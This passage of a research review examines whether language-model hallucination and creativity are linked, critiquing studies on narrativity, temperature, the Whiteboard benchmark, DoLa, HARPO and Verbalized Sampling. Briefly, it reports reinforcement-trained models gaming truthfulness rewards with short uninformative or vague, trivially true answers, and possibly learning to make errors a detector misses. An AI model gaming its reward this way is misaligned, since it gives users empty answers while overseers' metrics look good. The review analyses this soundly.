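In FaithDial, the gap in narrativity between hallucinated and truthful replies is a little over half a standard deviation. In HaluEval it is about a tenth, and the 75th percentile is higher for truthful replies (0.768) than for hallucinated ones (0.759). Narrativity is also a poor predictor of whether any single reply is hallucinated. Sui and colleagues fitted a regression to 43,842 replies, and its coefficients imply that moving from FaithDial's truthful average to its hallucinated average raises the probability of a hallucination label only from 66.7% to 68.1%.

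The FaithDial figures describe replies written by people, not language models. In the original conversations, one person asked about a topic and another answered with the help of a Wikipedia passage. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) defines a hallucination as anything the passage does not support, including true statements, opinions and personal experiences. In an example from *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), a person asked about surfing answers "I absolutely love to surf". The reply is labelled a hallucination, although its writer may well surf. Personal disclosures like this made up 50.9% of the hallucinations in a sample of these conversations.

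An anecdote resembles a Reddit story more than encyclopedia prose does. The truthful category included replies that copied the passage and replies with no content, such as "Sounds good". The gap in narrativity may therefore come from the difference between talking about oneself and talking about the passage.

BEGIN mixes human replies with the output of three early models, and the results for one of them, CTRL, point to the same conclusion. Its developers had trained it to avoid pronouns and keep to the passage. On the Wikipedia conversations, 36.0% of CTRL's replies were labelled hallucinations, against 81.2% of GPT-2's, though many of CTRL's other replies just copied the passage. Training a model not to talk about itself would probably lower both its narrativity and its hallucination rate, whether or not it became less inventive.

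For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) instructed ChatGPT to write plausible false replies and then select the most convincing ones, but they took the true replies from an existing dataset. The false and true replies therefore differ in author as well as in truth. ChatGPT was also following instructions, like the model that invents an article for the novelist, so its false replies are not cases of a model presenting an invention as fact.

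Even a clean difference in narrativity would be weak evidence about creativity, because a familiar anecdote can score high and an original proof will score low. Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies were more coherent, which they regard as a benefit, but narrativity explained almost none of the variation in coherence (pseudo-R² of 0.004).

### Counting wrong answers and different right answers

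He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, used a measure closer to useful novelty, because it gives credit only for correct answers. They tested four of Meta's Llama models, which have between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The questions came from a trivia collection and from Google searches, and each had at least three accepted answers. A technique called early exit makes a model answer from an intermediate layer instead of the last one, so He and colleagues could sample 50 answers per question at each layer. For layer i they computed

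S_H(i) = N_e(i) / D(i)

S_C(i) = N_D(i)

where S_H is the hallucination score, N_e the number of wrong answers and D the number of samples. S_C is the creativity score, and N_D is the number of different correct answers. If 10 of the 50 answers are wrong and the other 40 amount to three different answers, S_H is 0.2 and S_C is 3. To decide whether two correct answers differed, a program turned each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It merged answers with a similarity of at least 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1.

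When He and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, the creativity and hallucination scores both went up. The larger models also tended to score higher on both than the smallest one. The researchers concluded that creativity always comes with hallucination in language models.

However, the creativity score can be too high, because an answer counted as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it. A model that gave the same name every time, with different words around it, could earn credit for several answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes that the extra variety at higher temperatures can include variation unrelated to hallucination. The comparison of model sizes is also weak, because it uses only four models, from different generations of Llama.

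On the other hand, each wrong answer leaves one fewer sample that could be a new correct answer, so a rise in errors should by itself lower the variety score. Variety rose anyway, which suggests that temperature had a real effect on these models.

He and colleagues also looked for the layer with the best balance by averaging 1 − S_H with a rescaled S_C. The rescaled score is 1 for the layer with the most variety and 0 for the layer with the least, however close the two are. If the layers ranged from 1.9 to 2.1 different answers, that gap would count as much as the gap between error rates of 0% and 100%. They recommended layer 8 of 32 for one model and layer 4 of 40 for another. Each is a compromise between the two scores under one choice of weights. This doesn't show whether different parts of the model produce the errors and the variety, which is a question for interpretability research.

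### Temperature as a common cause

Raising the temperature makes every unlikely answer more likely, whether it is right or wrong. The two scores can therefore rise together even if the right and wrong answers come from unrelated processes. Suppose someone asks a model for a moon of Jupiter, and it has three candidates: Europa with a score of 4, and Io and Titan with a score of 1 each. Titan is a moon of Saturn. The temperature formula then gives these results:

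| | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Europa (right) | 99.5% | 90.9% |
| Probability of Io (right) | 0.25% | 4.5% |
| Probability of Titan (wrong) | 0.25% | 4.5% |
| Average number of different right answers in 50 samples | 1.12 | 1.90 |

Variety and errors both rise with temperature, but nothing in the example connects Io with Titan. The model might have learned about Io from an astronomy textbook and linked Titan to Jupiter through a separate confusion. Deleting Titan from the candidates at temperature 1 would reduce the error rate to zero, and Io would still appear in about 91% of sets of 50 samples, compared with 90% before. Variety and errors can therefore rise together even when developers could remove the errors without reducing variety.

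In other studies, temperature has less effect on fabrication. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of longer conversations about law, research, medicine and code, reports a negligible effect. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, gave 35 open models sets of documents and asked about things the documents never mentioned, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Roig tried four temperatures from 0 to 1. The fabrication rate was lowest at a temperature above zero in 53% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

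Roig takes this as evidence that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. But three of the four temperature settings were above zero, so the lowest rate would fall at one of those three about 75% of the time by chance alone. Temperature zero therefore had the lowest rate somewhat more often than chance would predict. The choice of model mattered far more than temperature. With the shortest documents, the models' lowest fabrication rates ranged from 1.19% to 78.27%.

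*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) found a much steeper effect. Accuracy fell in every model as the temperature rose, by over 60% in some small models. However, the test used only questions that each model had already answered correctly, so accuracy had little room to rise.

Lowering the temperature has little effect on errors to which a model assigns high probability. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) resampled confident false answers ten times each. At temperatures up to 0.5, 82–86% of the new answers contained the same invented name. At 0.7 the figure was still about 70%, and the right name appeared in fewer than 7.1% of the answers. At 1.0 the invented name became less common, but only because the answers became incoherent.

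Raising the temperature doesn't increase creativity much either. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared sets of 990 ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories the ideas covered from 22 to 23, and at 2.0 much of the text was garbled. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no discernible correlation between temperature and convergent creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) used a word-association test, in which the trade-off between novelty and appropriateness seemed stricter at high temperature, so some of the added novelty was not useful.

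The joint rise that He and colleagues observed may therefore be specific to small models and to a score that counts different answers. Thakral and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, where false memory was linked more to the number of ideas than to their originality.

### Whiteboard: 79 models and 80 shared prompts

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, compared models instead of temperatures. They ran 79 models from 18 providers once on each of the 80 prompts in their benchmark, Whiteboard, and got 6,229 usable responses. The tasks include stories, code, analogies, scientific hypotheses and the consequences of an impossible premise. Fixed rules, not an AI judge, score each response for both imagination and hallucination.

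Each prompt specifies what the model may invent. In one story task, Priya has a broken compass and has to get visitors out of a building. According to the fact sheet, she remembers left and right by touch, and the marble floor has raised cracks. One model had her feel the cracks and use them as a map. This solution is new, but everything in it comes from the sheet.

In another task, Otto, who can identify coins by their weight, has to return a lost pouch in thick fog. A model wrote that Otto worked out from the coins' weight which spice stall they came from, and that the stallholder knew the owner. Nothing on the sheet supports either claim.

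Whiteboard uses a "support gate" to stop unsupported invention from earning full credit for imagination:

I_gated = I_raw × g

Here I_raw is the initial imagination score and g, between 0 and 1, measures how well the response keeps to what the prompt allows. If two responses have an initial score of 0.8, and g is 0.9 for one and 0.25 for the other, their gated scores are 0.72 and 0.20. A third version, the residual score, also subtracts some of the hallucination score:

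I_residual = I_gated − β × H

where H is the average hallucination score for that kind of task and β is a fixed weight. (The result cannot go below 0 or above 1.)

Tang and colleagues calculated 189 correlations across the models, pairing seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination under each of three versions of the scores. After corrections for multiple testing and controls for overlapping formulas and general capability, 23 remained significant, and 22 of those were negative. The exception was a correlation of +0.27 between analogies and unsupported detail. They dismiss it as an artefact of the significance threshold, which is plausible because a 5% false-discovery rate allows for about one chance result among 23.

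For each of the 55 prompts with enough variation in the scores, they also correlated imagination with hallucination across the models' responses. All 55 correlations were negative, with a median of −0.63. They conclude that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination, not a by-product of it.

### How much of the negative correlation comes from the scoring?

The 22 negative correlations come from only nine different pairings of imagination and hallucination, because Tang and colleagues counted a pairing again each time it passed with another version of the scores. Across all 63 pairings, the median correlation was between −0.10 and −0.14, depending on the version.

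Subtracting a hallucination score from an imagination score can create a negative correlation where none existed. Suppose two models have the same gated score of 0.6, but hallucination scores of 0.1 and 0.5. With β at 0.5, their residual scores are 0.55 and 0.35, so the model that hallucinates more appears less imaginative. The gate can have a similar effect, since it penalises departures from the prompt that may also count as hallucination.

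These two steps don't explain everything, however. Five pairings passed with all three versions of the scores, and their correlations were about as strong before the gate and the subtraction as after them:

| Imagination in | Hallucination as | Raw | Gated | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Unsupported detail | −0.60 | −0.66 | −0.56 |
| Stories | Drift from the given characters or setting | −0.52 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
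| Impossible premises | Breaches of logic or physics | −0.56 | −0.59 | −0.61 |
| Code | Factual conflicts, such as made-up functions | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.60 |
| Hypotheses | Overclaiming or wrongly refusing | −0.56 | −0.55 | −0.48 |

The two strongest residual correlations, between analogies and false transfer (−0.81) and between hypotheses and faulty citations (−0.69), are less secure because neither passed with the raw scores.

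The definitions of imagination and hallucination also overlap, which is a deeper difficulty. Even the raw imagination scores include signals of support, such as whether a story keeps to its fact sheet. A model that keeps to the sheet therefore gains imagination points and avoids hallucination points for the same behaviour. Tang and colleagues come close to conceding this overlap when they describe each of their main pairings as "a single operation read from two sides".

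The control for overlapping formulas cannot remove the problem. It holds constant any signal used in both scores, but the scores in the main pairings share no signal, so their correlations don't change. Two separate signals can still measure the same thing, as counts of correct and wrong answers would. Correlating hallucination with the rarity of the ideas alone would be more informative.

Still, the rules allow a response to score high on both measures. One prompt asked what would happen if footsteps left glowing marks for a minute. A model answered that companies would sell floors that enhance the glow and that security systems would detect it. Whiteboard gave this answer the top score for imagination. It also gave it the top score for breaches of logic, because the prompt allowed no magic beyond the marks.

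Definitions affect the results even more in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 6,000 responses by six models to scientific tasks. A response is an "intelligent hallucination" if AI judges give it at least 4 out of 5 for originality and value and at least 3 for feasibility. It doesn't have to contain anything false. A "defective hallucination" has errors and lacks innovation or practical use. Yang and colleagues found no simple positive relationship between the two and infer that developers may be able to reduce the defective kind while keeping the intelligent kind. But if one category requires value and the other a lack of it, a response can hardly belong to both, so the more of a model's responses fall into one category, the fewer can fall into the other.

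### General capability and human ratings

A better model may write more imaginative stories and also make fewer mistakes. The standard way to check for this is a partial correlation, which estimates how imagination (I) and hallucination (H) would correlate among models of equal capability (C):

r_IH·C = (r_IH − r_IC × r_HC) / √((1 − r_IC²)(1 − r_HC²))

Each r on the right is the ordinary correlation between the two quantities in its subscript. Whiteboard's overall correlation between imagination and hallucination was −0.41. If capability correlated at 0.7 with imagination and at −0.5 with hallucination (both invented figures), the numerator would be −0.41 + 0.35 = −0.06 and the denominator would be 0.62. The partial correlation would be about −0.10, so capability would account for most of the original correlation.

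When Tang and colleagues controlled for capability, the overall correlation fell to −0.093, but they may have overcorrected. They measured capability by a public leaderboard score where one was available, and otherwise by the average of the model's other imagination scores. Holding imagination partly constant will weaken any correlation with imagination, whatever its cause. The correlations for the nine specific pairings remained after the control, though some became noticeably weaker. For example, the correlation between raw story scores and drift went from −0.52 to −0.36.

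A single capability score may not settle the matter, because a model can be good at finding facts and still fabricate answers when the facts are absent. In Roig's study, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions whose answers were in a document, but fabricated answers to 53% of questions about things that weren't in it. Fabrication rates also depended more on model family than on size, which suggests that developers' training choices strongly affect them. Those choices could affect imagination scores too.

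The correlations across models in Whiteboard are based on very small differences in average imagination. Differences between prompts account for 74.5% of the variance in imagination scores, and differences between models account for 0.41%. Even with all 80 prompts, Tang and colleagues could tell apart only 54 of 1,653 pairs of models.

Much of the link may instead arise within single responses. If a model misreads a prompt, its response may score low on imagination and high on hallucination, even if the model is normally both imaginative and reliable. Such errors would produce negative correlations on individual prompts. If stable differences between models were the main cause, averaging over 80 prompts should remove noise and strengthen the correlation, but the averaged scores correlated more weakly (−0.41) than scores on the typical prompt (−0.63). The 55 prompts are also not independent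 evidence, since the same models answered them all and the responses were scored by similar rules.

Random sampling does not seem to cause the correlation. When Tang and colleagues ran 43 of the models at temperature 0, the overall correlation strengthened from −0.33 to −0.72. But the models' imagination rankings changed considerably, correlating at only 0.585 between the two settings.

Human ratings are the best protection against mistaking an effect of the scoring rules for a real correlation. Two people rated 6,640 responses from 0 to 4 for imagination and for unsupported content, without knowing which model had written them. For individual responses, their ratings agreed fairly well with Whiteboard's scores, with correlations of 0.72 for imagination and 0.69 for hallucination. Across models, however, the correlation between human ratings of imagination and of unsupported content was only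 −0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to +0.11). Tang and colleagues note that a single five-point rating may be too coarse to detect the link, and they acknowledge that human ratings have not confirmed a link as strong as their scores suggest.

"Antidote" is therefore too strong a word, because it implies that making a model more imaginative would make it fabricate less. Tang and colleagues agree that only an experiment that changes a model could show this. Their results are much better evidence against the opposite claim, that imaginative models must fabricate more.

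### Outputs, temperatures and models

The reply about surfing helps to explain why the three studies disagree. Sui and colleagues count "I absolutely love to surf" as both story-like and unsupported, which strengthens a positive correlation. He and colleagues would count it as an error and give it no credit for creativity. If the Wikipedia passage were a Whiteboard fact sheet, departing from it would lower the reply's imagination score and raise its hallucination score, which would strengthen a negative correlation.

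Correlations across outputs matter most to anyone who wants to filter a model's responses. If the most original responses are also the false ones, removing the false ones will also remove much of the originality. Testing this requires many responses from one model to the same prompt at the same temperature, and separate raters for originality and truth. Sui and colleagues compared replies by different writers in different conversations, and Whiteboard has only one response per model and prompt. He and colleagues sampled each question 50 times, but they gave wrong answers no credit for creativity, so they could not tell whether the wrong answers were the original ones.

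Correlations across temperatures describe what users can expect when they change the setting. They reveal little about how the model produces its candidates.

Correlations across models can show whether a developer or user has to accept more fabrication to get more imagination. On Whiteboard's human ratings, any such trade-off is at most slight, because the confidence interval excludes correlations above +0.11. But a correlation across models can't establish whether a single mechanism produces both fabrication and imagination.

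## Intervention studies: changing fabrication or novelty and measuring the other

To find out whether making a model fabricate less also makes it less inventive, researchers have to change one and measure the other. Few have measured both properly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a paper on training models to give more varied answers, notes that most evaluations assess diversity and quality separately. The best experiments so far show that training can reduce fabrication and improve creative writing in the same model, but training for only one can make the other worse.

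### Three methods that reduce fabrication

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested how three existing methods for reducing hallucination affect creativity. They expected a general loss, because the unusual associations that creative work needs can look like errors.

Chain of Verification makes the model check its own draft:

1. The model drafts an answer.
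2. It writes questions that would test the draft. If the draft says that a bridge opened in 1932, one question might be when the bridge opened.
3. It answers these questions and turns the answers into recommended corrections.
4. It writes a final answer that follows the recommendations.

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, changes how the model chooses each token. Like early exit, it reads predictions from intermediate layers. At each step, DoLa finds the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. It then scores each token x by

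log q_N(x) − log q_M(x)

where q_N(x) is the token's probability at the last layer and q_M(x) its probability at the earlier layer. DoLa considers only tokens that the last layer already finds fairly likely.

Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Australia is", and only two tokens are likely enough to count. The last layer gives Sydney 50% and Canberra 40%, while an earlier layer gives Sydney 40% and Canberra 10%. Ordinary decoding favours Sydney. DoLa divides each token's last-layer probability by its earlier-layer probability, which gives 50/40 = 1.25 for Sydney and 40/10 = 4 for Canberra. After normalisation, Canberra's probability is 4/5.25, or 76%. The method is based on the assumption that a token is more reliable if its probability grows by a larger factor between the two layers.

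Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents for passages related to the prompt and adds them to the prompt. The model can then use those passages as well as what it learned in training. Banerjee and colleagues searched coding tutorials, documentation and published programs, and added the three best matches. They used retrieval only for programming tasks because there was no obvious collection to search when the task was to write a short story.

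### Measuring creativity in programs and stories

The programming benchmark, NeoCoder, consists of 199 competition problems with about 30 human solutions each. The model solves each problem under a growing list of up to five restrictions, each of which bans a programming technique. The convergent score is the share of programs that pass every test and avoid every banned technique. The divergent score is the average, over all programs, of

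|T \ H| / |T|

where T is the set of techniques in the model's program and T \ H is the part of that set that appears in none of the human solutions. A program that uses four techniques, one of which no human used, scores 0.25.

In the story benchmark, CS4, a model revises a GPT-4 story to meet between 7 and 39 constraints. The convergent score multiplies the story's coherence by the share of constraints it meets. The divergent score measures how rarely word sequences repeat. It multiplies together the shares of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that are distinct. For "the old bear saw the old bear", the score is 4/6 × 4/5 × 4/4, or about 0.53.

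Banerjee and colleagues ran each condition three times and compared the average with the same model's score without the method. The approximate changes in divergent scores were:

| Model | Verification, programs | Verification, stories | DoLa, programs | DoLa, stories | Retrieval, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | up to +12.5% | +5% to +8% | −2.5% to −1% | down to −8% | −3% to +1.5% |
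| Llama 8B | +2% to +4% | +5% to +8% | −1% to −0.5% | −3% to −2% | down to −5% |
| Mistral 7B | −3% to +2% | about +2% | −2.5% to +3% | −3% to −2% | −2.5% to +2.5% |
| Qwen-Coder 7B | +2% to +4% | not tested | −1% to −0.5% | not tested | −0.5% to +1.5% |

Convergent scores hardly changed. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that verification increases divergent creativity, DoLa reduces it, and retrieval has no real effect. Because the pattern recurs across model families and sizes, they consider it inherent to language models.

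### Small effects, and no count of fabrications

The percentages are relative, so a gain of 12.5% would raise a score of 0.20 to 0.225. Retrieval changed scores by between −5% and about +3%, which Banerjee and colleagues treat as no effect. Nearly all of DoLa's changes on programs fall within the same range. Most of them are decreases, which is some evidence of a real loss, but the losses on stories are clearer, and the 8% figure comes from the smallest model.

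The divergent scores are also poor measures of useful novelty. NeoCoder's formula does not require the program to work, so a program that fails every test can get full marks for using unusual techniques. A list of random words would get a perfect score on CS4's measure, and shorter texts tend to score higher because they have less room for repetition.

Verification also gives the model an advantage unrelated to truth, because it writes a draft, questions, answers and a new version, while the model without verification writes only once. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that questioning widens the search for ideas, but acknowledge that they did not isolate the cause. A fairer comparison would let the model without verification rewrite its draft at similar length without checking any facts.

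The most serious gap is that Banerjee and colleagues did not measure fabrication. They relied on earlier evidence that the three methods reduce it, but a method that corrects factual answers may have little to correct in a short story. If verification had reduced fabrication and increased useful novelty in the same outputs, that would have been evidence against a single process behind both, but the study cannot support that conclusion without measuring fabrication. The researchers could at least have counted made-up functions in the programs, as Whiteboard does.

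The effect of retrieval depends on what the search finds. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the technical tutorials they retrieved were of little help because competition problems are often presented through a short story. Wong, Goes and colleagues found much larger effects in *How Context Injection Shapes Creativity in LLM-Generated Alternative Uses*, where they added short passages to requests for new uses of everyday objects. Passages on random subjects raised average novelty ratings from 69.0 to 85.4 out of 100, and passages about the object raised them to 80.8. After a passage about the virginal, an early keyboard instrument, one model suggested using a fork to pluck its strings.

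However, the four models that wrote the answers also rated them. Other measures favoured different kinds of passage, and Wong and colleagues warn against equating any one automated measure with creativity. They also did not check whether the answers were true.

### The layers that predict unusual programs

To explain DoLa's effect, Banerjee and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a program would use unusual techniques. They used only programs that worked and obeyed the restrictions, including some written with the hallucination-reduction methods because such programs were scarce. The probes worked best on early layers and when the model had already received about 40% of the program. They infer that DoLa reduces creativity because it subtracts the predictions of layers that contribute to creativity.

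The probes' success could have a simpler explanation. Early layers tend to represent mostly the words themselves, and the first 40% of a program may already contain the unusual technique. A probe could then identify the technique from its vocabulary without detecting anything about how the model came up with it.

Banerjee and colleagues next tried to reverse DoLa's effect. They took the five layers with the highest probe scores (set A) and the five with the lowest (set B), and scored each token by

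DoLa score + 0.5 × (Σ_A log q_a(x) − Σ_B log q_b(x))

Here q_a(x) and q_b(x) are the token's probabilities at a layer in set A and a layer in set B. The formula favours tokens that are likely at the layers in set A and penalises those that are likely at the layers in set B. Divergent scores rose in Llama and Qwen-Coder without a fall in convergent scores. The researchers conclude that divergent and convergent creativity may be separable.

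But for the programming tasks, they measured the gain relative to DoLa, so part of it may only have reversed a loss that DoLa caused. They tested stories on one model. They call the layers in set B "anti-correlated" with creativity, but their chart ranks layers by how well the probes predict creativity. Poor prediction suggests that a layer carries little information about creativity, not that it works against it. Probes trained on Llama's programs did not improve Qwen-Coder, but probes trained on Qwen-Coder's own programs did, so the method has to be fitted to each model.

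To prevent errors, DoLa removes some of what early layers favour, and the new formula puts some of it back. Checking whether the errors also returned could have directly tested whether invention and error depend on the same layers, but Banerjee and colleagues did not do this.

### Training a model to make fewer false claims

Training can change a model's behaviour more than these methods do. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To score an answer, their program retrieves related web pages, and a second language model looks for contradictions. An answer with no contradictions earns 1 point, and an answer with even one earns nothing. "I don't know" therefore earns a point. Training maximises

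average reward − β × D

where D measures how far the model's output has moved from the original model's, and β sets how much that matters. When β was too low, the model learned to earn the reward with very short, uninformative answers.

Chen and colleagues compared this all-or-nothing reward with one based on the share of an answer's claims that the documents support. The results for an 8-billion-parameter model were:

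| | Original model | All-or-nothing reward | Share-of-claims reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 27.6% | 42.3% |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | 54.7 | 53.9 | 42.2 |

Both rewards cut false claims in long answers by a similar amount, but only one damaged chat quality, so the damage came from the design of that reward, not from the reduction in false claims. Under the share-of-claims reward, the model learned to make vague statements that were trivially true.

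With the all-or-nothing reward, the average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6. Almost all of the drop was in wrong claims, which fell by about 16, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

On one set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training. Training seems to have changed whether the model offers its guesses, with little effect on their accuracy. We would expect this from a shared generator with a separate check. But the result isn't conclusive, because the model may not have formed those guesses when it declined to answer.

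In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares two answers to ordinary requests and picks the better one, which does not measure invention. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if any general score fell by more than 10%, which made a large drop less likely. A reward for general answer quality instead slightly increased false claims in long answers, from 61.9% to 65.4%.

### Training for faithfulness, for writing and for both

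Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test in both directions in *HARPO*. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model in several ways, then measured the share of summaries that contained anything the source document did not support and an AI judge's score for creative writing on 250 prompts.

| Training | Summaries with unsupported content | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|---|
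| None | 7.34% | 16.95 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.72% | 9.74 |
| Writing only | 24.31% | 43.35 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.73% | 28.83 |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 27.54 |
| HARPO with the tasks in reverse order | 9.64% | 34.30 |

When models are trained for one goal at a time, both numbers fall or rise together, as the one-mechanism hypothesis predicts. HARPO, however, reduced unsupported content and improved writing, and it did the same in the four other models that Yu and colleagues tried.

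HARPO rewards good writing only in answers that a detector judges free of unsupported content. These answers earn 1 point plus a reward for their writing. An answer with flagged passages gets no writing reward and a penalty proportional to the flagged share of its text. For example, an answer with 50 of its 1,000 characters flagged scores −0.05. Training starts with 95% creative tasks and ends with 95% tasks based on a source.

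The comparison with the original model rules out a single process that can only raise or lower both measures together. The original model had room to improve on both, but there is still a trade-off among the trained versions. From HARPO to the averaged reward, the reversed order and writing-only training, the writing score rises from 27.54 to 43.35, and unsupported content rises at every step, from 1.08% to 24.31%. Limited training may explain part of this trade-off, because training on stories leaves less time for summaries.

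Length may explain another part. Writing-only training made summaries longer and longer, while faithfulness-only training made them short. A long summary has more chances to include an unsupported statement, and one such statement is enough for the whole summary to count as unsupported. On a separate question-answering test, writing-only training slightly lowered the rate of unsupported answers, from 3.29% to 2.66%, so it did not increase fabrication in every task.

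The detector that supplied the rewards also judged the final summaries. In a test on human-labelled summaries, it missed 39% of those with unsupported content, so training may have taught the model to make errors that the detector misses. The detector was also trained on writing preferences from the benchmark that Yu and colleagues used to test writing. They trained each version only once.

Even with a perfect detector, the two scores would come from different tasks, so a model could improve both by learning to keep to a source when it has one and to invent when it does not. Developers would want this, but it only requires telling a novelist's request from a student's. The model might still be unable to tell a real article from an invented one when the student asks.

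### Making models more varied

The reverse experiment is to increase variety and see what happens to accuracy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, set out to counter mode collapse. Asked five times for a joke about coffee, a model may tell the same one every time (the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged). Zhang and colleagues blame the human ratings used in post-training, because raters tend to prefer familiar text. In their analysis, post-training changes the probabilities of equally good answers to

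p_after ∝ p_before^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

where α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the base model. They estimated α at about 0.57 from one set of ratings. If β were 0.1, γ would be 6.7, and two equally good jokes with probabilities of 60% and 40% would end up at about 94% and 6%.

Their remedy needs no training. The user asks the model for, say, five jokes with the probability of each. Across several models, diversity scores rose from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems and from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories, on a scale of 0 to 100. Quality ratings for the stories fell slightly, from 59.3 to 56.5.

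Factual accuracy did not fall. On 300 factual questions, the answer the model rated most probable was right 32.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% for ordinary prompting. But Zhang and colleagues tested variety and accuracy on separate tasks, so this does not show whether the most original lines in a poem or essay were also the false ones.

Questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state", are a better test because the same answers can be used to measure both variety and error. With ordinary prompting, the models gave only about 10% of the possible right answers but made almost no mistakes. With Verbalized Sampling, they gave 67% of the right answers, and 96% of their answers were correct. The models had presumably already learned the other states but kept repeating a few of them. The error rate could be much higher for questions whose answers they have learned less well.

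The probabilities may add little. Asking only for a list produced 64% of the right answers, with the same 96% precision. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling did no better than a plain request for all the answers, and sometimes did worse. On one set of questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

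Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 for plausible but wrong solutions to school maths problems, which could serve as training material. With an ordinary prompt, 34% of its solutions were wrong, compared with 74% with Verbalized Sampling. Verbalized Sampling did not make the model less accurate on the factual questions, where it scored 44.0% with either prompt.

Training for creativity has had mixed effects. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained three models on Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue, such as "platform" for "chair", "altar" and "stage", and a partner guesses which words it refers to. Models earned points when the partner found the right words and lost points for wrong guesses. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved on eight of ten creativity benchmarks but got slightly worse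 at reasoning. The two smaller models got better at reasoning but became less creative. The benchmarks did not cover factual accuracy, so worse reasoning is the closest available sign that a model became less accurate.

### Pairing a generator with an external checker

Codenames is useful for training because the game itself scores every clue. An external score can also filter a model's ideas without any further training. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, uses this approach to search for better algorithms:

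1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any version of the program.
2. The system picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them in a prompt together with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it. It can start with cheap tests, so that bad proposals fail early.
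5. The system adds promising versions to the database and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, from 1969. Many of the model's proposals were useless or broken, but the evaluator discarded them.

Proof checkers do the same job in mathematics. A person or a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted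 proof for the case with no outside force. Terence Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* that this proof also has a computer-checkable version.

A proof of an open problem is new by definition, and the checker ensures that it is correct, so a system can produce useful novelty without asserting anything false. This refutes the claim that invention requires false assertions, but not the weaker claim that it requires generating false candidates. AlphaEvolve's discarded proposals fit the weaker claim well.

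Nor does the success of such systems reveal how the model inside them works. Suppose each candidate independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The probability that at least one of 10,000 candidates is right is

1 − 0.999^10,000

which is more than 99.99%. A perfect checker will find it, whatever mechanism the model uses. The check is separate from the generator because engineers put it in a separate program. If they removed it, the same model could still give the student a false citation.

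### When there is no reliable checker

A checker has to be extremely accurate if most candidates are wrong. Suppose it accepts every right candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones. Of the 10,000 candidates in the example, it would accept about 10 right ones and 100 wrong ones, so about 91% of those accepted would be wrong. A model trained against a weak checker can also learn to exploit it, as happened with the share-of-claims reward.

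Even with a proof checker, people must decide whether the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask. A checker would accept both the proof with an outside force and the proof without one, although they establish different results.

Developers have to use documents or another model to check a claim about an obscure person or a hypothesis that nobody has tested. The two rewards that Chen and colleagues compared treat new claims differently. If no web page mentions a claim, the all-or-nothing reward does not penalize it because nothing contradicts it, while the share-of-claims reward does because nothing supports it. Neither reward distinguishes a correct but unpublished conjecture from an invented citation.

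Fiction has no external standard of correctness, so the checker has to rely on people's taste or on a model that imitates it. Zhang and colleagues found that human ratings favor typical text, so a checker trained on such ratings will hold back some unusual answers just because they are unusual.

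## Behavioural tests of self-monitoring: source attribution, confidence and abstention

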